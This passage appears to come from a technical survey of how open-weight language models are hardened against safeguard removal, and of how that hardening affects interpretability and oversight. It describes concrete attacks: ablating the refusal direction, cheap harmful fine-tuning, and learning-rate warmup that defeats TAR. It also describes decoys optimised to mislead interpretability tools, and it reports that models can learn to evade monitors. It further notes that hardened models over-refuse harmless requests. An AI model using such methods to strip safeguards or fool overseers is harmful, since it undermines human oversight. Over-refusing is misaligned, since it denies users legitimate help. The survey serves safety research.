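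Suppose a model refuses when a score r = Σ wᵢhᵢ is above zero, where the h's are activations and the w's are weights. In one model, a single weight of 10 acts on an activation of 1, so r = 10. In another, 100 weights of 0.1 each act on activations of 1, which also gives r = 10. A person editing by hand has to find one weight in the first model and 100 in the second. Fine-tuning lowers each weight in proportion to its activation. If each step lowers a weight by 0.1 times its activation, the first model needs 100 steps to reach r = 0 and the second needs one. If the second model instead had weights of 1 and activations of 0.1, it would also need 100 steps. Spreading the safeguard across more weights doesn't slow down an attacker who uses fine-tuning in either case.

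Software protection has a similar weakness. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, attacked programs that check their own code for changes. A modified operating system lets the checks read an untouched copy of the program while the processor runs an altered one, so the checks all pass however well the developer has hidden them.

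Ordinary language models are further evidence against the premise that being hard to understand is enough to make a model hard to change. People understand only a small part of what happens inside these models, yet a few steps of fine-tuning can remove their refusals.

The premise also depends on there being a safeguard to remove. If a model never learned a dangerous skill, an attacker has to teach it the skill instead of removing a safeguard.

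### Safeguards in plain view

A safeguard can also be easy to find and still hard to remove. For example, one program might protect a file by comparing the password with a stored copy and opening the file if they match. An attacker can cut out the comparison. Another program might use the password as the key to decrypt the file. Even an attacker who completely understands that program's published code can't open the file without the password, because there is no comparison to cut out.

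Language models have no exact equivalent, since an open-weight model has to answer anyone's harmless questions without requiring a key. But a developer could make refusal depend on a component that the model also needs for ordinary work. An attacker who disabled that component would ruin the model, but an overseer might be able to identify it and explain what it does. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning tie a safeguard to the model's general ability in this way.

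A developer can protect a safeguard from attackers in at least two ways. One is to hide it, for example behind decoy directions that mislead a search, which directly harms interpretability. Another is to make removing it take more work, which also makes the safeguard harder to correct but need not make the model harder for an overseer to read.

### What training rewards

Developers usually make a model tamper-resistant by simulating an attack during training and rewarding the model for withstanding it. This objective doesn't directly reward or penalise how easy the model is to interpret, so the effect depends on which attack the developer simulates and which solution training produces.

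If the simulated attack disables components one at a time, training may favour backup components, which are harder to remove and harder for an overseer to detect. If the attack fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, training may favour weights from which fine-tuning progresses slowly, which could be either readable or unreadable. The argument is strongest when the simulated attacker uses an interpretability tool to find the safeguard, because training then rewards the model for defeating a tool that the overseer may also use. Researchers have found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it while continuing to misbehave.

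Training is very unlikely to produce anything as strong as iO. It improves a model through many small changes, each of which must help a little, whereas a cryptographic construction typically gives no protection until all its parts are in place. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) also considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the paper's iO-based construction. It finds it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in an informal sense, and notes that reverse-engineering neural networks is still an active area of research.

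Informal obfuscation could be enough to defeat today's overseers, because their tools fail on disguises much weaker than cryptographic ones. But hardening a model doesn't always favour obfuscation. The robust GPT-2 had a smaller circuit at high faithfulness, at least on one task.

### What a defender can detect with the whole program

Christiano and colleagues studied how much a defender gains from having a complete description of a model. As an example of hidden behaviour, they used a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that no efficient inspection will reveal. Christiano and colleagues therefore gave the defender the easier job of deciding whether a particular input is the trigger.

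They define this job as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and a function f from a class F. The function labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, and has to tell which.

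The defender sees the full description of the function and can test it on random inputs. The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it in advance, they might start with a function that already had a backdoor and then remove the backdoor, and the defender could not tell the two functions apart.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best possible success rate is 1 − Θ(dε), or 50% if that is higher. Here Θ hides a constant factor, and d is the VC dimension of the class F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. A larger d means a more flexible class.

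The defender does this by learning the function afresh from a limited number of examples. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. After training on 200,000 random examples, a good learning method mislabels a new input at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%, of the time. Those examples have at most a 20% chance of including an input the attacker altered. The defender repeats this many times with new examples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's output. The proof guarantees a success rate of about 98.5% with these numbers.

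This defence does not involve examining how the function works. Christiano and colleagues consider that unsatisfying for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns by itself to behave well only when it seems to be in training. If ordinary learning produced the deception, relearning the function could reproduce it.

Decision trees allow a much faster defence that does look inside. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A leaf that is k questions deep receives a fraction 1/2^k of uniformly random inputs. Suppose the trees have 1,000 leaves and the attacker may alter the answer on at most one input in 2^40. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and another in the altered tree. If both leaves were less than 20 questions deep, the trees would disagree on more inputs than the attacker may alter. The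 chance that a random input goes 20 or more questions deep in the original tree is at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. The trigger therefore almost always reaches a deep leaf in the altered tree, and the defender can detect it by counting the questions.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function reaches its answer. This is encouraging for interpretability, since a defender who can read the function's structure doesn't need to relearn the whole function. But small rearrangements can defeat simple methods of reading that structure. Thomas Read found a logical formula, built without cryptography, whose trigger can't be detected by watching each gate for unusual inputs, although the trigger is obvious in an equivalent version of the formula.

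Christiano and colleagues proved that, for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with the whole program and the suspicious input. The proof assumes that iO and one-way functions exist. (A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.) This is a worst-case result about what an attacker can construct deliberately, so it doesn't give the probability that a hardened language model would be unreadable. The paper left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, a more restricted class.

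### The developer's private record

Whether the defender fails on circuits depends on what the defender knows. Christiano and colleagues note that anyone with the key used to construct the altered function could easily detect the trigger. They add that a developer who suspects deceptive alignment has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which may make up for any obfuscation.

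Software companies have always been able to keep a readable version of the programs they obfuscate. In Aucsmith's system, programmers work with ordinary source code, and a tool scrambles the compiled program only when a customer installs it. The customer's copy is unreadable but does the same thing as the company's version.

An AI developer might try to copy this by studying a model before hardening it and releasing only the hardened version, but this would probably work less well. An obfuscator preserves a program's behaviour exactly, so an explanation of the original also covers the obfuscated copy. Hardening a model through training can change its behaviour, and hardened GPT-2 became noticeably worse at completing dates. The explanation of the original model might also be poor, since a neural network has no human-written source code.

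A better record would describe the hardened model itself, including which components the hardening changed and which examples it used. This record would help the developer's own staff, but sharing it with many outside auditors would increase the risk of a leak to attackers.

### Detecting tampering instead of preventing it

Sometimes it is enough to know whether someone has changed a model. A developer can compute a hash of the weights file, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does, and sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that their copy is the one the developer released. Slides by Collberg and Thomborson (2000) describe a related idea, a fragile watermark that any modification destroys, so its presence proves a file is authentic.

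Signatures don't require the developer to hide or entangle anything, so they make a model neither easier nor harder to interpret. Aucsmith's programs also verified signatures, but they ran on machines an attacker might control, so Aucsmith had to hide the checking code. A hospital checking whether its copy of a model is genuine has no reason to sabotage its own check, so the checking code can be public.

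However, a signature doesn't prevent tampering. Someone who fine-tunes a model to help with a weapon already knows it has changed and can ignore the invalid signature. Signatures also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer questions about its products invalidates the developer's signature just as an attacker would.

A watermark designed to survive modification could help investigators trace a tampered model to its source, but strong obfuscation would limit which watermarks could work. Barak and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, efficient iO rules out even a weak form of watermarking that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. Anyone could remove such a mark by obfuscating the marked program, because the result would look the same as an obfuscated copy of the unmarked one. A mark could survive only if it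 changed some of the program's outputs.

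## Refusal hardened against being edited out

Refusal is a good test of the obfuscation argument because, in many chatbots, it is easy to find and remove. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It identified a single "refusal direction" in each model by taking the difference between the average activations on harmful requests and the average activations on harmless ones.

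Removing a direction means deleting the part of each activation that lies along it. Without the refusal direction, the models complied with most of the harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

This let attackers remove refusal while barely damaging the model. In the largest model from each of five families, removing refusal changed scores on a general knowledge test by at most 1.4 points, but lowered scores on a truthfulness test by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

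The refusal direction also helped people who want to understand or protect models. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) uses it to strengthen refusal. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that four quite different prompt attacks all push activations away from the refusal direction. When the researchers held activations along that direction at their usual level for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

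A single direction is still a simplification. Arditi and colleagues were unsure what their direction means, but suggested it might represent "harm" or "danger". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability, and found that their directions differed. Analysis with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggested that all 11 kinds share a core of features, with further features that shape the style of each.

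Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and others that found a direction for harmfulness in the model's activations on the request and another for refusal in the activations just after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Refusal may be so concentrated partly because of how developers train it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-parameter model and linked the concentration to training examples whose refusals begin in much the same way. More varied openings spread refusal over more dimensions and made it harder to remove. Developers therefore have some control over how concentrated refusal is.

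### Training against perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while an attack perturbs the activations of a chosen layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta. One was the original, one was trained further against perturbed word embeddings (as in the GPT-2 experiments), and one was trained further against perturbed activations in the fourth layer.

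The researchers computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless request in each of 100 pairs. They then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along each of the two strongest directions. Finally, they removed each model version's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests that version still refused.

| Version | Variation along strongest direction | Variation along next strongest | Still refused after removal |
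|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Embedding training | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues found that two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation after latent training, up from 54% in the original model. They had expected the training to disperse refusal, but concluded that it makes refusal more concentrated and therefore easier to remove once someone has found the model's own direction.

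The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap, so latent training may not have changed how easily refusal can be removed. Most of the extra concentration is in the second direction, which means a single vector describes refusal only slightly better than before. Embedding training nearly doubled the share of requests the model still refused but hardly changed the concentration, so something else must also affect how well refusal survives.

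It is also unclear whether the model became easier to read. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was simpler to summarise, but when the researchers plotted activations in two dimensions, the two groups overlapped more than in the original model. Harmful requests could therefore be harder for a monitor to detect. But two-dimensional plots leave out most of the information in a layer, and the researchers did not train a probe to check.

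### Training the model to refuse without the direction

A more direct defence is to remove the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. Yu and colleagues did this for harmful requests, recomputing the direction every few steps as the model changed. When they then attacked the models by removing the direction, 10.4% of harmful requests succeeded on Llama-3-8B, down from 53.3% before this training. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. General knowledge scores changed by less than a point.

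Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removed the refusal direction at random layers and words. In their preferred setting, each layer had a one in four chance of losing the direction at any given word. The signal therefore almost never got through all the layers intact, but the model usually had later layers in which to rebuild it. Attack success fell from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to zero on Gemma-7B. On Llama-2-7B it fell only from 90.4% to 36.9%.

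The two teams' results conflict on whether recomputing the direction during training works. Xie and colleagues computed it once, before training. When they tried recomputing it during training, as Yu and colleagues had done successfully, attack success on Llama-3-8B stayed at 75.8%. The outcome evidently depends heavily on small choices in training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also simulated removal during training and got a weaker result, a fall from 93% to 49%.

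The defence can also make a model refuse too much. When Xie and colleagues trained a model without removing the refusal direction, it refused 20% of harmless test requests. The rate was 28.5% in their preferred setting and 49.5% when they removed the direction everywhere during training. Hardening refusal this way may therefore create more mistakes that an overseer would later want to correct.

Researchers often say such training works by spreading refusal over many directions, but neither team measured how refusal was arranged in the hardened models. It could instead lie along one new direction that the usual comparison of averages misses, or later layers could restore it whenever it is removed.

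Refusal that is spread across a model may still be readable. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that refusal in small, ordinary chat models was distributed over several directions but could still be decoded. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, disabling any single one of the 336 attention heads left refusal fully intact. An overseer could tell when such a model was going to refuse, but would have trouble finding a small part to correct.

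If later layers restore refusal, deleting the direction would tell an overseer little about its normal role, as with GPT-2's backup heads.

### Decoys

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal mechanism largely unchanged but makes it hard to find. The method adds a decoy signal to the model that is large on harmful requests and small on harmless ones, but plays no part in refusal. Comparing average activations on the two kinds of request then mostly reveals the decoy.

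Suppose harmful requests shift a model's activations by 1 along the refusal direction, and the developer adds a decoy of size 5 at right angles to it. With refusal on the first axis and the decoy on the second, the difference between the averages is (1, 5). It has length √26, or about 5.1, and lies arctan(5), or about 79 degrees, from the refusal direction.

Removing this estimated direction eliminates only about 4% of refusal's squared length. The share removed equals the squared cosine of the angle between refusal and the estimate, and that is 1/26 here.

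That calculation applies to a refusal signal that appears without its decoy. If the two always occurred together in the ratio 1 to 5, their sum would lie exactly along the estimated direction, and removing that direction would delete both. This may be why attack success was still 92% when Muhamed and colleagues tried a simpler decoy that kept a fixed ratio to the refusal signal.

In the version that worked, the decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal. It is generally added before the layers that matter most for refusal, or early among them. This version plausibly works because the attack deletes the decoy in the early layers, so the refusal signal that later layers produce is mostly free of the decoy and loses little.

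The measured angles were even larger than in the example. In the middle layers of three models, the cosine between the true and estimated directions was within 0.05 of zero, so the angle was between about 87 and 93 degrees.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the standard attack's success rate fell from 85% to 1.8%. It was below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. The defence takes about two minutes of computing per attempt, whereas the trained defences in the comparison took one to 15 hours.

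The decoys helped much less against an attacker who adapts by searching again after each removal. In the worst case, attacks succeeded 65% of the time against a version with more varied decoys, designed to resist repeated searches. They succeeded 73% of the time against the undefended model, 58% against the best of the trained defences, and 75% against a separately tuned version of the decoys.

However, the repeated attack reduced the defended model's conversational quality more. By the time attack success reached 65%, its quality score had fallen from 7.67 to 6.17 out of 10. The undefended model reached 73% with a score of 7.47. The decoys therefore leave a determined attacker with a worse chatbot, but they don't stop the attack. Muhamed and colleagues also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model.

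Comparisons of attack success rates between papers are unreliable. For latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B, Muhamed and colleagues report a rate of 6.8%, Yu and colleagues 45%, and Xie and colleagues 91%. The papers use different test requests, judges and versions of the attack, so a low figure in one paper isn't evidence that its defence is better than one tested elsewhere.

Other defences are also designed to hide refusal. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) defends against "abliteration", a nickname for removing the refusal direction. It replaces the activations that cause refusal with random stand-ins and adjusts the parts of the model that use them, so that the model behaves as before. The defence raised refusal scores after an attack by only 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B. The gain on Gemma-2-9B was 14.70 points, but that model lost more of its usefulness.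 A newer defence, *INSEP* (2026), is designed to make the refusal direction inseparable.

The decoy method is the clearest example so far of hardening that works by defeating an interpretability tool. While choosing the decoys, Muhamed and colleagues repeatedly simulate the search for the refusal direction and reward decoys that make its result useless. Attacks still succeeded 72.3% of the time with random decoys at right angles to the refusal direction, and 43.2% of the time with decoys chosen without the simulated search. Much of the protection therefore comes from optimising against that search.

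### What a probe would show

Muhamed and colleagues did not test whether decoys interfere with probes or audits, so we can only infer the consequences for oversight. Most likely, an overseer could detect harmful requests at least as well as before but would be wrong about what makes the model refuse them.

Suppose the activations in the example also vary randomly between requests, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An overseer builds a probe from the difference between the two groups' averages and sets its threshold halfway between them. Adding the decoy widens the gap between the averages from 1 to 5.1 and raises the probe's accuracy from about 69% to more than 99%. But about 96% of the gap that the probe then measures comes from the decoy.

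An overseer who judged the probe only by its accuracy might conclude that it had found the cause of refusal. One who also removed the decoy direction would see the model keep refusing and realize that this conclusion was wrong, but still wouldn't know the real cause.

Collecting more data would probably not help the attacker. When Muhamed and colleagues varied the number of requests of each kind from 32 to 1,024, the standard attack's success rate stayed between 6% and 12%. The estimate is wrong because the decoy is actually present in the model, so averaging over more requests only measures it more precisely.

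The probe could also give readings that are too low on borderline requests. An innocent medical question might produce half the refusal signal of a plainly harmful request. If the decoy grows with the square of that signal, it will be a quarter of its usual size, and the probe's reading will drop to about 26% of its reading for the harmful request. An overseer looking for questions that the model is close to refusing would tend to underestimate how close it is.

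A monitor might avoid these problems by detecting whether the model recognises a request as harmful, instead of whether it is refusing. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that models recognise harmful requests and carry out refusals in different layers. If models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, a defence that disguises only the refusal direction might leave the harmfulness signal readable. Nobody has tested this on a model with decoys.

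### If the developer keeps the original model

A developer who adds decoys has an advantage over everyone else, because they can estimate the refusal direction beforehand and they know exactly which parts of the model they changed.

Muhamed and colleagues used this knowledge to correct a fault that their own defence causes. With decoys, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fully answered 91.6% of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process, down from 94.8%. They chose a direction specific to harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, roughly at right angles to the true refusal direction, and removed it. The model then answered 99.2% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, and attack success was 1.0%.

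Overseers want to make this kind of correction, and it worked on a hardened model. But it used the true refusal direction, which the decoys hide from outsiders. An outsider could look for a direction linked to mistaken refusals, but would find it harder to check that removing it left refusals of dangerous requests intact.

Keeping the original is less useful when hardening retrains the refusal mechanism itself. Xie and colleagues attacked several hardened versions of Llama-3-8B in two ways, removing either the direction they found in the hardened model or the one they had found in the original:

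| Version | Attack success, hardened model's own direction | Attack success, original model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.0% | 87.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.2% | 48.0% |
| Random removal during training | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Xie and colleagues use random removal during training. The original direction controlled refusal before this training, but removing it afterwards has almost no effect. A developer who had studied only the original model would therefore have an outdated explanation and would need to start again with the hardened model. Their only advantage over outsiders would be their training records.

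Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful requests. After this training, the original refusal direction was a much better guide to the hardened model than the direction found in the hardened model itself, so a private copy of the original direction would have been valuable to an overseer but dangerous if an attacker obtained it. The reverse was true on Llama-2-7B, where removing the hardened model's own direction succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 7.9% for removing the original direction.

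Whether the developer avoids the problem depends mainly on how they hardened the model. Adding decoys leaves their earlier understanding of the model mostly valid, because the underlying refusal mechanism is largely the same, but retraining can make that understanding obsolete.

The defence also depends on the developer's private knowledge staying secret. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the original model, but the models they tested are already public without decoys. The defence would protect a new model only if the developer added the decoys before first releasing it.

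Related models could also reveal where refusal lies. Abbas and colleagues found that the refusal direction from their latent-trained model was more effective than the other directions they tried, even on the two versions it didn't come from. Developers often release several versions of a model, and one without decoys might show roughly where to look in the others. This is a guess, since nobody appears to have tried it against decoys.

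### What outside auditors lose

An auditor who has only the released weights is in the same position as the attacker assumed by the decoy defence. The auditor can still test the model's behaviour and train probes to detect harmful requests. The main loss is the ability to find the cause of refusal and adjust it.

Knowing that the developer used decoys would not be enough to undo the disguise. Muhamed and colleagues tried three ways of identifying and disabling the altered neurons using only the released weights. Attacks then succeeded at most 17% of the time, compared with 80% for the undefended model, so these methods undid only a small part of the disguise. The researchers also describe how a developer could make the altered neurons harder to spot.

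Decoys might also make it harder for auditors to find things other than refusal. Suppose an auditor finds a strong signal that appears on requests about weapons and has no visible effect on the answers. The developer says it is a decoy, but it could also be a hidden behaviour that hasn't yet been triggered, and the auditor can't easily tell which without the developer's records.

The developer could give the auditor the true refusal directions. For Llama-3-8B, with one direction of 4,096 numbers for each of its 32 layers, that is about 131,000 numbers, compared with the model's eight billion weights. The auditor could verify the directions by removing them from the model on a secure machine and checking that it stops refusing. But an attacker who obtained the directions could probably remove them too, and the developer couldn't change the copies of the model already in circulation.

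Letting auditors examine the original on the developer's own computers would reduce that risk, but it would also limit full inspection to people the developer invites. If a hospital downloaded the hardened model and found that it refused ordinary questions about drug doses, the hospital would probably have to ask the developer to correct it, or fine-tune the model and risk weakening its other refusals.

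## Weights hardened against harmful fine-tuning

Hiding a refusal direction doesn't stop someone who fine-tunes the model, so developers have also tried to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Some scramble the activations that fine-tuning would build on, some make the weights hard to train, and some make harmful training wreck the model's general ability. These approaches affect an overseer's tools differently, and most of the effects are unmeasured.

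### How fine-tuning removes a safeguard

The attacker collects harmful requests with compliant answers and trains the model to predict the answers. Each step changes the weights θ by

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the model's loss on those answers and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, recount an experiment in which ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

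A small amount of fine-tuning is enough to make a model answer harmful requests because the model already has the ability to answer them. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that safety mechanisms occupy a small share of the weights and leave harmful abilities in place. In one of the paper's own experiments, a linear probe distinguished harmful text from harmless text no better after a harmful fine-tuning attack than before it, so the attack probably used information that the model already had.

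### Scrambling activations on harmful text

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced, train a model until its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. Let r(x) be the original activations at a chosen layer and r′(x) those of the model in training. The loss is

ReLU(cos(r(x), r′(x))) on harmful text, and ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖ on harmless text.

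If the original activation were (3, 4), training could bring the loss to zero by rotating it 90 degrees, to (−4, 3). Because of the ReLU, rotating it further to (−3, −4), which is only the original with its sign flipped, would not lower the loss. Zou and colleagues delete the requests from many of the harmful training examples and keep the answers, so the model learns to break down while producing such an answer, even if an attacker has already got past its refusal.

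Circuit breakers worked well against attackers who changed the prompt, the embeddings or the activations. Average compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of general ability. But they did not protect against attackers who changed the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that after fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on a model with circuit breakers and 72.5% on the ordinary model.

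Representation noising is aimed at fine-tuning from the start. It minimises

L_harmless + α·L_noise − β·L_harmful,

where L_harmless and L_harmful are the losses on the two kinds of text, and L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. If the activations had the same random distribution whatever harmful text the model read, instructions for two different poisons would look alike inside it, and later layers would have nothing to build an answer from.

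Raising the loss on harmful text without adding noise mostly changed the last layers and gave little protection against strong attacks. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at the highest learning rate tested, such a model scored 0.77 for harmfulness, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model and 0.12 for the noised one. The early layers mattered most. When Rosati and colleagues kept roughly the first ten layers fixed during the hardening, a weaker attack produced a score of 0.72, compared with 0.10 when every layer could change. Fixing the last dozen layers made no difference. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the removal has to begin in the lower layers. So a developer probably can't confine the noise to a few late layers and leave the rest readable.

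Rosati and colleagues also ran 15,000 texts, half of them harmful, through a model and its hardened version, and trained a linear probe on the average activations at each layer. The probes were significantly less accurate on the hardened model, which is direct evidence that a defence against fine-tuning can make a model harder to read. However, the test used an earlier version of the method, and a statistically significant drop can still be small. Harmful and harmless text also remained separable along one axis in a two-dimensional plot of the last layer, so an overseer would still have a detector, though a less accurate one.

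Circuit breakers might make harmful output easier to detect. Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the beginning of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. The activations diverged sharply from the tenth layer on, before the model had generated any text, and those with circuit breakers often had much larger norms. The researchers conclude that a probe could detect this, though they trained their probes for models without circuit breakers.

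A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would probably do worse. One trained on the original model should reconstruct the rerouted activations badly, because they don't use the directions it learned. One trained on the hardened model might find a feature for "the circuit breaker has tripped" but few for the text's subject. The overseer would know that the model had processed something harmful but would have trouble finding out what. This is only a prediction, because Zou and colleagues' main experiments did not include an SAE.

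Probes on unhardened models can also block attacks. When a linear probe stopped Llama-3-8B's answer as soon as it detected harm, average attack success fell from 32.6% to 9.0%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers on the same attacks. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so the result makes it look more effective than it would be against attackers who did. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can still get much of the protection of hardening by reading activations without changing them, but users of an open-weight model can switch the probe off.

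### Making the weights hard to train

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is adversarial training in which the simulated attacker changes the weights. Its objective is

min_θ λ₁·E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂·L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is what the weights become after a simulated attack, E averages over attacks, L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe, and L_retain is low when the model remains useful. The training goes as follows:

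1. The developer installs an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this pushes the activations on hazardous text towards random vectors.
2. In the inner loop, the developer fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, typically on hazardous text.
3. At several points along the way, the developer computes L_TR on a separate batch of text, along with the gradient that would lower it.
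4. In the outer loop, the developer goes back to the weights from before the attack and changes them using the average of those gradients and the gradient of L_retain.
5. The developer repeats the second, third and fourth steps 750 times, drawing on different attacks.

The fourth step relies on an approximation. Suppose the simulated attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, and lowering it slightly from 2.3 would make the model worse at hazardous text. TAR then lowers the original weight from 2.0. An exact calculation would also account for how a different starting point changes the attack's whole path, but that takes a lot of computation with billions of weights.

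The choice of L_TR strongly affects how long the defense lasts. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, it learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps of the attack. The loss then fell again, so an attacker only had to keep training. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded entropy, meaning that the attacked model should be as uncertain as possible about the next token. With Llama 3's vocabulary, complete uncertainty corresponds to a loss of ln(128,000), or about 11.8. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.1% for the correct token. The same attack defeated an earlier unlearning method in under 20 steps.

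| Llama-3-8B | General knowledge | Hazardous biology, before attacks | Hazardous biology, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The last column averages the results of 26 fine-tuning attacks, which overstates the defence's strength because a real attacker would keep the best result. Six of the 26 raised TAR's score above 50%, and one raised it to 68%. TAR was less effective at preserving refusal. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

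Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated why some attacks failed. The gradients were enormous in the first few steps, and the researchers suspect that the resulting updates moved the weights so far that the model broke. An attacker can avoid this by starting with very small steps. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps and then lowered it again, the loss fell smoothly to zero and the model regained most of the hazardous knowledge.

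If they are right, much of TAR's protection comes from how the loss changes when someone alters the weights, and has little to do with how the model stores or processes knowledge. A probe or an SAE examines activations while the weights stay fixed, so neither would reveal this barrier, and the barrier wouldn't interfere with either of them. On harmless text, an overseer's tools might work about as well as before, since L_retain penalises changes to the activations there, although the fall in general knowledge suggests that it doesn't preserve everything. On hazardous text, the scrambling from TAR's first step should disrupt an SAE much as circuit breakers would. The paper's main experiments didn't test probes or SAEs.

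### Tying harmful training to general ability

Henderson and colleagues introduced "self-destructing models" in 2022. They simulated fine-tuning while training small language models, looking for weights that would adapt easily to harmless tasks but not to harmful ones. The resulting model mainly fails to learn harmful tasks, and an attacker who trains it enough can still succeed. TAR builds on this idea.

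SEAM, a method by Wang and colleagues, adds cos(g_h, g_b) to the training loss, where g_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b is the gradient on ordinary ones. Minimizing this term pushes the two gradients toward opposite directions. In a model with two weights, for example, g_b might be (1, 0) and g_h might be (0.6, 0.8) before hardening. A harmful training step of size 0.1 then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and the ordinary loss by about 0.06. If hardening changes g_h to (−0.8, 0.6), a step of the same size still lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 but raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08.

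The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients. If g_b were a tenth as long, the step would raise the ordinary loss by only 0.008, and a short attack might do little damage. Wang and colleagues therefore also raise the model's starting loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. In one test they hardened Llama-2-7B using seven categories of harm, then attacked it with examples from seven others:

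| Learning rate of attack | Ordinary model, harmfulness | Ordinary model, general ability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strong attacks ruined the model, as intended. The weakest attack did better than the researchers' summary suggests. It narrowly met the standard they use elsewhere in the paper for a compromised model, which is harmfulness above 10 with general ability still above 30.

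SEAM deliberately creates a limited form of functional entanglement. It makes harmful training and general ability conflict, but it doesn't require both to depend on the same components. A probe for harmful requests would probably still work, because the model has to recognise those requests to refuse them. An SAE might also fit well, unless the step that raises the harmful loss distorts the activations. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, since they plotted gradients and not activations. SEAM may be hard to remove without being hard to detect, because anyone with the weights could find the trap by computing and comparing the two gradients, but knowing about it wouldn't be enough to remove it.

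Among the papers on circuit breakers, representation noising, TAR and SEAM, only the one on representation noising includes a probe trained on the hardened model. None of the main experiments in these papers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How well the defences hold

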